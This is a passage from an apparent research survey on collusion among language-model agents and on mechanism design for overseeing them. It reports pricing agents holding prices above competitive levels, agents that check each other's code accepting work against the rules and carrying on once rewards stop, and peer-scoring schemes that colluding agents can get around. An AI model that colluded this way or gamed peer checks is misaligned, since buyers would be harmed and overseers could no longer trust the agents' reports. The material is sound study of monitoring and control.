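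When agents with the two prompts competed in one market, the agent with the profit prompt charged more and earned less. A seller therefore can't rely on that prompt to raise its profit unless its rival uses a similar one. The average price was still 1.69 when agents were told to prefer earlier profits to later ones, although this should have made them more willing to undercut. They also mentioned price wars more often in their plans. The high prices aren't limited to GPT-4, since the profit prompt led to an average price of 1.79 in a February 2026 rerun with GPT-5.2.

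### Fear of a price war

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Nearly all of those were about avoiding one, and 60% came from agents with the profit prompt. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished sessions, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it set a price again. In 3,024 tests, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original session. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so erasing the insights can't explain both results.

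In one round, one sentence moved the price by about 9% of the 0.452 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The effect might build up over a session. Still, the experiment shows that worry about price wars contributes to high prices, but it doesn't show that this worry accounts for most of them.

Fish and colleagues also looked for retaliation in the recorded prices. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit prompt lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next round, and an agent with the undercutting prompt by about 0.002. They consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But a seller that cares only about its current profit would also lower its price after a rival's cut, and by more than these agents did.

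### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test directly for punishment. Like Calvano and colleagues, they force one seller to cut its price for a single round, but they do this in a copy of a running market and compare the rival's next price with its price in the original. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that then also charges 1.63 has matched the cut in full. A rival that only maximises its current profit would follow by a little over a third of the cut, so Tran and Yu count only a larger response as punishment.

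Of nine language models tested without training in the market, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, matching a 10% cut in full. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Prices in two sessions were still falling after 100 rounds, which makes these results hard to compare with the 300-round sessions of Fish and colleagues.

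The other models sometimes wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. Many seemed to set prices by habits about numbers. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency unit by ten, which changes nothing about the market, prices moved relative to the competitive and monopoly levels in six of seven tests. A model they told to care only about the current round also produced the pattern that Fish and colleagues had linked to punishment. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of punishment, though the experiment with replaced plans doesn't depend on it.

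Tran and Yu then trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals. Against copies of itself, it learned to charge its cost plus 0.5, close to the competitive price, whatever the rival did. Against a rival that always copied the model's last price, it learned to keep its price high. Against a rival that kept undercutting the monopoly price, it learned to match the cuts.

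Whether trained against the copying rival or the undercutting one, agents typically charged 2.00 when playing against copies of themselves and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Only a forced price cut could distinguish the two groups. Agents trained against the copying rival ignored a 10% cut, so undercutting them would have been profitable. Those trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, and it lost money in four of nine training runs. A principal could break up a pair that ignores price cuts by getting the agents to experiment, but if the agents match cuts, the principal would have to weaken that response.

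None of these models learned to start the price war that would have stopped the undercutting, even though starting one early would have earned more than matching the price cuts. In roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut, the models tried a price war between 5 and 23 times per run. When the researchers forced a war in one response out of ten, the model learned to use it, but mostly in situations like those where they had forced it.

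### Mixed markets

Sellers in a real market are unlikely to use identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents in the same market, mostly using a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They ran each combination of agents ten times, with up to 1,000 rounds per run, and stopped a run early if prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts, and short-sighted agents had a discount factor of zero. The competitive prices for three or more sellers in the table follow from the demand formula.

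| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Two patient, one can't see the other's prices | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 1.47 |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51* | 1.47 |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58* | 1.47 |
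| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| Five patient | 1.51* | 1.31 |

*Prices never settled, so this is the lowest price in the final round.

Two patient agents needed 195 rounds on average to meet the stopping rule, which itself takes 100 rounds, so their prices had settled after about 95. Using a smaller model for one seller delayed settling by more than 250 rounds but hardly lowered the price. In a typical session the larger model held a steady price, and the smaller one experimented for a while and then followed.

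Hiding one seller's prices from the other had a much larger effect. Keppo and colleagues explain it with a model in which a rival notices a price cut with probability $\rho$ and then punishes it forever. Keeping the price high is worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least

$$\frac{\pi^D - \pi^C}{\pi^D - \pi^C + \rho\,(\pi^C - \pi^N)},$$

where $\pi^C$ is the profit from colluding, $\pi^D$ the profit from undercutting and $\pi^N$ the competitive profit. At a price of 1.78 in this market, these are 0.323, 0.355 and 0.223. A seller then needs a discount factor of 0.24 if its rival notices every cut, and 0.76 if it notices one in ten.

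In one session, the better-informed seller tried a price of 1.65, apparently to see whether the other would follow it upwards. The other seller stayed at 1.60 because it couldn't see this price. The better-informed seller eventually settled at 1.55, just below the other's price.

Hiding prices had less effect with GPT-5-mini, where the average price fell from 2.31 to 2.09. Both averages are above the monopoly price, and at 2.31 each seller earns only about 0.24 a round, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 for a monopolist. Buyers pay far more than under competition and sellers gain almost nothing, so this looks more like bad pricing than successful collusion.

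The results for larger markets are less reassuring than Keppo and colleagues suggest. They report that five sellers charged only 3% more than the competitive price, but they used the competitive price for two sellers, which is 1.47. The competitive price for five sellers is 1.31, and the sellers charged about 15% more than that. Three sellers charged, on average, exactly what a monopolist selling all three products would charge. That price is also twice their cost, the same round number that Tran and Yu's trained agents chose, so it may not reflect any skill at colluding.

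### Collusion that outlasts its cause

A principal that discovers collusion might remove the incentive for it or replace one of the agents. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested both responses with language models that check each other's work. Two trial runs in markets could not test them because new agents did not price competitively to begin with.

In each episode, two agents look for bugs in code, send each other short messages about what they found, and accept or reject each other's work. The rules let an agent accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, which never fits into the 200-character messages. But the agents earn points when their verdicts match whether the work was done properly, so accepting usually earns them points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusion when both agents accept. After a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued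 it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
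| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs of agents colluded only if they had received a reward, but once they had started, their memory was enough to sustain the collusion. Erasing part of that memory often failed to stop it. Without the record of past messages, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding, but DeepSeek continued.

Replacing one agent after the reward had stopped ended the collusion, because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, while pairs of new agents began colluding in 4 of 15. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. Collusion between Q-learners is easier to break up. Cahyono cites earlier work in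 which it ended when they faced a new rival, because each had adapted to the partner it trained with.

The most effective change was to make the rule possible to follow. When the agents learned that complete logs could now get through, they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. This also shows how far the setting is from a price cartel, since accepting a summary is a reasonable response to an impossible rule and harms no buyer. If pricing agents are equally persistent, replacing one seller's software won't be enough, and the remaining agents' notes and price histories will also need to be cleared.

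### Agents that can send only numbers

Pricing agents can signal only through their prices, but Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, gave pairs of GPT-4o agents a separate channel that carried only numbers. Each agent had to communicate by sending ten decimal or hexadecimal (base-16) numbers per round, without any agreed code. For comparison, other pairs could write freely in English, stayed silent, produced numbers with no instruction to communicate, or received random numbers from a computer. Because the numbers were separate from the agents' moves, this was cheap talk with a very small vocabulary rather than implicit signalling.

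The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, a "harmony" game in which cooperating is always better, and a "snowdrift" game in which each player should do the opposite of the other. The payoffs printed for the snowdrift game rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, so its results are hard to interpret. The researchers gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish personality and had each pair play either one round or ten.

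Numeric messages rarely increased cooperation. Two cooperative agents cooperated fully in the ten-round games whatever channel they had. When a cooperative agent met a selfish one in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt, free text led to more cooperation than any kind of number did. In the one-round versions, these mixed pairs cooperated less when they could send decimal numbers or free text. The clearest gain came in the ten-round snowdrift game, where pairs with hexadecimal messages cooperated more than silent ones. Pairs that received random numbers from a computer also cooperated more than silent ones, so the content of the messages can't explain the gain.

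Buscemi and colleagues also compared how cooperation changed from round to round. The correlation with the free-text games was 0.49 when agents sent decimal messages and 0.44 when they sent no messages. This small difference suggests that the agents were mostly responding to the game itself.

The numbers were not random. In the one-round harmony game, 65% of the decimal numbers were 5, which is the payoff when both players cooperate, and in the ten-round version 83% were. On a scale where 1 means completely random, the entropy of the ten-round messages was 0.21, compared with 0.95 for numbers the agents wrote without being told to communicate. Buscemi and colleagues interpret this as structured signalling, though they could not work out what the numbers meant.

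However, low entropy is poor evidence that the numbers mean anything, because an agent that always sends 5 has the lowest possible entropy and conveys nothing. A better test would be to give an agent the numbers from a different session and see whether it changes its move, much as Fish and colleagues replaced their agents' plans.

### Instructions, penalties and more sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies for collusion in the market of Fish and colleagues, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same two prompts. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty that grew with the size and duration of a seller's overcharge, which the agents weren't told about and saw only as reduced profits. The last was a third seller that set random prices around 1.47. Each average comes from seven sessions.

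| Remedy | Price, profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

With the profit prompt, prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven sessions after the warning and in three of seven with the penalty. By the end, the penalty took less than 5% of these sellers' profits on average. An unexplained penalty had little effect in Cahyono's experiment, but the agents there were already colluding when it began. Garra applied the penalty from the start. A regulator would also need to know the sellers' costs and demand to calculate the overcharge.

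Instructions can have a much stronger effect on other models. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, their average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. At that price, each agent earns about 0.02 a round, a tenth of the competitive profit. Either could more than triple its profit by charging about 1.33 while the other stayed at 1.04, so few firms would keep such an instruction voluntarily, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could check the prompts. GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it would not help a seller collude, but such an assurance is no better as a safeguard.

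*Institutional AI* (2026) also compared an enforced rule against collusion with one stated only in the prompt, in markets where firms choose quantities instead of prices. According to Cahyono's summary, the enforced rule worked, but the prompt-only rule was unreliable.

Adding a seller can help or harm buyers, depending on how it sets prices. Garra's random seller brought prices down, partly because a third competitor lowers the competitive price anyway. But when Keppo and colleagues added a third patient agent that used the same model as the other two, the average price rose from 1.80 to 2.00.

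A no-regret competitor might be a better choice. Cahyono cites a 2025 paper by Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan in which a single participant with a no-regret strategy can break algorithmic collusion. But it can't force prices down if the others don't react to it, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed earlier with a seller that uses a fixed price distribution. Several of the models that Tran and Yu tested ignored their rivals. Against a model that always charges 2.00, the most profitable price is about 1.69, so a no-regret seller would learn to charge roughly that, and buyers would still pay well above 1.47.

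## Rewards that depend on what other agents report or do

Garra's penalty for overcharging works only if the regulator knows the sellers' costs and demand. A principal that knows less may still be able to use one agent to check another. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) constructs two such schemes for AI agents whose preferences the principal doesn't know. Peer scoring makes an agent's reward depend on what the other agents report, and coupled rewards make it depend on what they do.

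### Scoring one report against another

In their example of peer scoring, the state of the world is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it is 1, both agents are of the "high" type. If it is 0, one agent is high and the other low, and each is equally likely to be the low one. Each agent knows only its own type. The principal wants both agents to take the action, 1 or 0, that matches the state, but each agent prefers action 1 whatever the state is.

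The principal could work out the state from honest reports, because both agents are high only when the state is 1. To get honest reports, the principal treats each report as a prediction of the partner's report and scores it. A high agent believes that its partner is high with probability 2/3, and a low agent is certain that its partner is high. The score is twice the probability the prediction gave to the partner's actual report, minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If both report high, for example, each scores $2 \times \tfrac23 - (\tfrac49 + \tfrac19) = \tfrac79$.

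| Own report | Partner reports high | Partner reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the partner is honest. A high agent expects $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac79 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac19 = \tfrac59$ from reporting high and $\tfrac23 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$ from reporting low. A low agent gets 1 from reporting low and 7/9 from reporting high. Honesty is therefore better by 2/9 for both types.

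The principal also has to make the agents act on what it learns. When it tells an agent to take action 1, it deducts 1 from that agent's reward, which cancels the agent's preference for the action. It also infinitely penalizes disobedience. Both agents' actions then always match the state. Without the reports, the principal could do no better than to order the same action every time, which would be right in half of cases.

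### What the scores require

Bergemann and colleagues prove that a principal can use such scores to get any behaviour the agents are capable of, provided that no two types of the same agent hold the same beliefs about the others (the separation condition). If the agents' types were independent, a high and a low agent would make the same prediction, and no score could distinguish them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a scheme for eliciting honest grades that failed for this reason. It compared each grader's report with a statistic independent of what the grader had seen, so a constant report did at least as well as an honest one.

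In theory, scoring can deter lies even when types' beliefs differ only slightly, but the rewards must then be very large. Let $M$ be the most that an agent could gain from a lie apart from the score, and let $\delta$ be the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs. The principal must multiply the scores by a scale $\Lambda$ of at least $M/\delta$. In the example, $\delta$ is 2/9, so a scale of 4.5 would offset a gain of 1. If the two types' predictions differed by only one percentage point, $\delta$ would be 0.0002 and the scale would need to be 5,000. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) derives a similar minimum weight for mechanisms that run over several periods.

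Bergemann and colleagues assume unbounded rewards because increasing an AI agent's reward need not cost money. This assumption seems reasonable for a developer training its own agents, but not for a marketplace that has to pay independent sellers.

The principal also has to know what each type believes. The same problem arises in a result by Crémer and McLean, in which a seller uses the correlation between buyers' private information to take all their gains from the trade. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) shows that the seller cannot do this when it is too unsure about the buyers' beliefs.

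### Using the difference between two actions

In the setting with coupled rewards, both agents see the state $\theta$ and each chooses a number. The principal wants both numbers to equal $\theta$, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Agent $i$ would rather choose $\theta + b_i$. The principal doesn't know the bias $b_i$, but it knows the curve $b_2 = f(b_1)$ on which the two biases lie. The curve slopes downwards through the origin, so if one agent wants a number above $\theta$, the other wants one below it.

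The principal makes both rewards depend on the difference between the actions, $D = a_2 - a_1$. Bergemann and colleagues find rewards for which the only equilibrium is

$$a_1 = \theta - \frac{\eta}{2}(b_2 - b_1), \qquad a_2 = \theta + \frac{\eta}{2}(b_2 - b_1),$$

where $\eta$ is a positive number that the principal chooses. In equilibrium $D/\eta$ equals $b_2 - b_1$, and only one pair of biases on the curve has that difference. The difference between the actions therefore reveals both biases, and the slope of each agent's reward cancels its own bias. The loss is $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}(b_2-b_1)^2$, which the principal can make as small as it likes by reducing $\eta$.

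Suppose the curve is $b_2 = -b_1$ and the biases are 1 and −1. Without the rewards, the agents choose $\theta + 1$ and $\theta - 1$, and the loss is 2. With $\eta = 0.1$, the scheme amounts to a penalty of $4.5D^2$ on each agent. The agents then choose $\theta + 0.1$ and $\theta - 0.1$, and the loss falls to 0.02.

An equal charge works here because it draws the agents towards the midpoint between their favourite actions, which in this case is $\theta$. If the biases were 1 and −2, the midpoint would be $\theta - 0.5$. For the curve $b_2 = -2b_1$, the scheme charges agent 2 a little over twice as much as agent 1, and the agents end up at $\theta + 0.15$ and $\theta - 0.15$.

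The principal therefore has to know the curve. If it charged $4.5D^2$ and both biases were 1, both agents would choose $\theta + 1$ and pay nothing, and the loss would still be 2. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the biases can be any pair of numbers.

### When both agents always report high

Bergemann and colleagues' framework is static, so it doesn't address agents that meet repeatedly. The calculations in the rest of this subsection, which are not theirs, use the two-type example with a score scale of 1 and types that are independent across rounds.

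If both agents report high in every round, each earns 7/9. Honest agents average $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac59 + \tfrac14 \times 1 = \tfrac23$. The agents earn more by ignoring their types, but the principal then learns nothing and orders the right action only half the time.

They can't sustain this in a single round, because an agent that expects its partner to report high can earn 1 by reporting low. In repeated play, they can threaten to return to honesty for good after any low report. Each can spot a low report from its own score, which drops from 7/9 to 1/9. With discount factor $\gamma$, always reporting high is worthwhile when

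$$\frac{7/9}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac23 \iff \gamma \ge \frac23.$$

A harsher punishment makes coordination easier. In a single round, there is an equilibrium in which one agent always reports high and the other always reports low. The agent reporting low earns 1 and would get 7/9 by switching, while the agent reporting high earns 1/9 and would get −1. If the agents punish a deviator by leaving it with 1/9 in every later round, a discount factor of 1/4 is enough for them to coordinate. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't help the principal, because it leaves these thresholds unchanged.

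The principal also cannot solve the problem by changing what it pays for each pair of reports. Honest agents both report high half the time, and otherwise one reports high and the other low. Their average pay is therefore halfway between what they would earn by both always reporting high and by taking turns to report low, so one of these strategies must pay at least as well as honesty. For example, if the principal paid each agent an extra 1/2 whenever its partner reported low, honesty would average more than always reporting high (0.79 versus 0.78) but less than taking turns (0.81).

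An occasional check on the state would help. If the principal learned the state in 1% of rounds, it could fine both agents whenever it found that both had reported high when the state was 0. Honest agents would never pay this fine, because they never both report high in that state. Agents that always report high would pay it in 0.5% of rounds, so a fine of 23 would make honesty more profitable for them.

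Coordination is less of a threat to coupled rewards, at least when the biases are 1 and −1 and $\eta$ is 0.1. Agents that maximised their combined payoff would choose about $\theta + 0.05$ and $\theta - 0.05$, which is closer to what the principal wants than the one-round equilibrium. They have no reason to both move away from $\theta$ in the same direction, because one would lose more than the other gained.

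### Making the good equilibrium the only one

Unique implementation requires every equilibrium of the rules to produce the outcome the principal wants. Peer scoring guarantees only that one equilibrium does, and Bergemann and colleagues leave the stronger requirement to future work. Economists have known about this difference since at least 1984, when Demski and Sappington found that optimal contracts for two agents can have a second equilibrium that both agents prefer. *Stopping Agents from "Cheating"* (Ma, Moore and Turnbull, 1988) addresses that problem.

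A principal can make hunting stag dominant in a stag hunt by promising payments, but it can't make honesty dominant if it sees only the reports. If an agent cares only about its score and its partner's report doesn't depend on the partner's type, the agent expects the same score from a given report whether its own type is high or low, so it has no reason to reveal its type. An equilibrium in which reports reveal nothing about types therefore always exists. More elaborate rules may not rule out unwanted equilibria. *Unique Implementation of the Full Surplus Extraction Outcome in Auctions* (Brusco, 1998) gives an example with correlated types in which no mechanism makes the seller's preferred outcome the only equilibrium outcome, though mechanisms with several stages can do so in the standard auction model.

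A more modest aim is to make honest reporting pay more than any other equilibrium. This is especially important when agents tend to observe the same thing. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives an example in which customers review a plumber who satisfies 75% of them on average. A customer whose report matches another's is paid \$1.54 if both are positive and \$2.62 if both are negative. Honest customers average about \$1.40. If everyone always reports negatively, each gets \$2.62, and nobody gains by being the only one to change.

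Jurca and Faltings propose comparing each report with at least four others and paying most when it matches all but one of them, so that unanimous reports earn little. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that, with two possible signals, a principal that knows each signal's probability can make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that a large class of mechanisms can't do this without such knowledge, because agents that agree to swap the words "good" and "bad" always earn at least as much as honest ones.

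In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) pay an agent 1 for matching its partner's current report and deduct 1 if its report matches the partner's previous one, so agents that always give the same report earn nothing. Honest reporting earns the most if each agent uses the same strategy in every round, but agents that can keep track of the round can earn more. If both report high in odd rounds and low in even ones, each always matches its partner's current report and never the previous one, so it earns the maximum of 1 in every round after the first.

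### Learning to give uninformative reports

Agents may reach an uninformative equilibrium without planning to. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers two graders who are paid for agreeing, and who each call an essay good if its quality is above some threshold. If a grader sees an essay exactly at the threshold and thinks the other will probably call it good, the grader expects to earn more by calling it good too. Both graders therefore lower their thresholds, which makes "good" even more likely to match the other's report, and this continues until they call every essay good.

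*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the same drift among people in an online experiment. In each of 20 rounds, three players privately received one of two kinds of sweet and were asked to report which kind. They couldn't talk, but they saw earlier reports. Honest reporting would have paid \$0.91 on average, while everyone reporting M&M's paid \$1.50. The share of games in which all three players used that strategy rose from 8% to about 46%.

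Gao and colleagues then tried a four-player payment rule that paid only \$0.15 for unanimous reports and an average of \$0.50 for honest ones. Unanimity almost disappeared, but the players did not settle on honesty in any game. When players received a flat \$0.90 whatever they reported, two thirds of them were honest throughout. The flat payment probably worked well because honesty took no effort in this task. Kong and colleagues also point out that nobody had told the players that honesty was an equilibrium.

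### Repetition can undo uniqueness

A contract with only one equilibrium in a single round can have others when it is repeated endlessly, as the folk theorem suggests. Chandrasekher (2015), in *Unraveling in a repeated moral hazard model with multiple agents*, studies workers who can see each other's effort when their employer can't. The employer pays each worker for a good report from a colleague, and offers a bonus for reporting a colleague who shirks. This leads to high effort in a single round, and also over any fixed number of rounds, because nobody would cover for a colleague in the last round, so an agreement to cover for each other unravels backwards from there. With no last round, the workers can keep shirking and vouching for each other indefinitely.

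Chandrasekher's solution tests statistically whether output is consistent with high effort. If the workers fail a test, the employer permanently cuts their pay to slightly below what they could earn elsewhere. The tests cover increasingly long periods, so they become more accurate. Workers who know they will fail have nothing left to protect, so their agreement unravels as it would before a known last round. In every equilibrium, the workers' and employer's payoffs approach those of full effort as the workers become more patient. Like the check on the state in the two-type example, the test uses information that the agents' reports can't change.

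Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, apply a stricter standard to a single game by asking when it has only one possible outcome even if the players let an intermediary, such as a cartel, coordinate their play. The two-type example does not meet this standard, because a cartel able to punish deviators could have both agents always report high.

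### Peer scoring with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests peer scoring on language models without having to know the models' beliefs. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the change in log probability. If the estimate rises from 10% to 20%, the score is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

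Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly worked less well.

Scores from small experts often tracked correctness better than scores from large ones. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer harms its prediction more. The results also varied by subject, with a correlation between average scores and accuracy of 0.80 across mathematics topics but only 0.02 in the humanities.

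They prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward when all the models share the same prior beliefs, but the proof doesn't cover groups that deceive together. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a participant generally scored higher by being honest, even when the other three were deceptive.

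That evidence is encouraging, but it only covers cases where one participant changes its answer while the others keep theirs. Agents in the two-type example also gain by abandoning a joint lie in a single round, yet they can still sustain the lie over repeated rounds. The participants in these collusion tests deceived because their prompts told them to, so the results don't show whether models would learn to coordinate for higher scores.

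Language models can also grade each other directly, without any prediction. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents scored one another's answers, and the scores agreed well with accuracy on two standard benchmarks. But the scores changed when the graders could see who had written an answer, which could let agents favour their partners.
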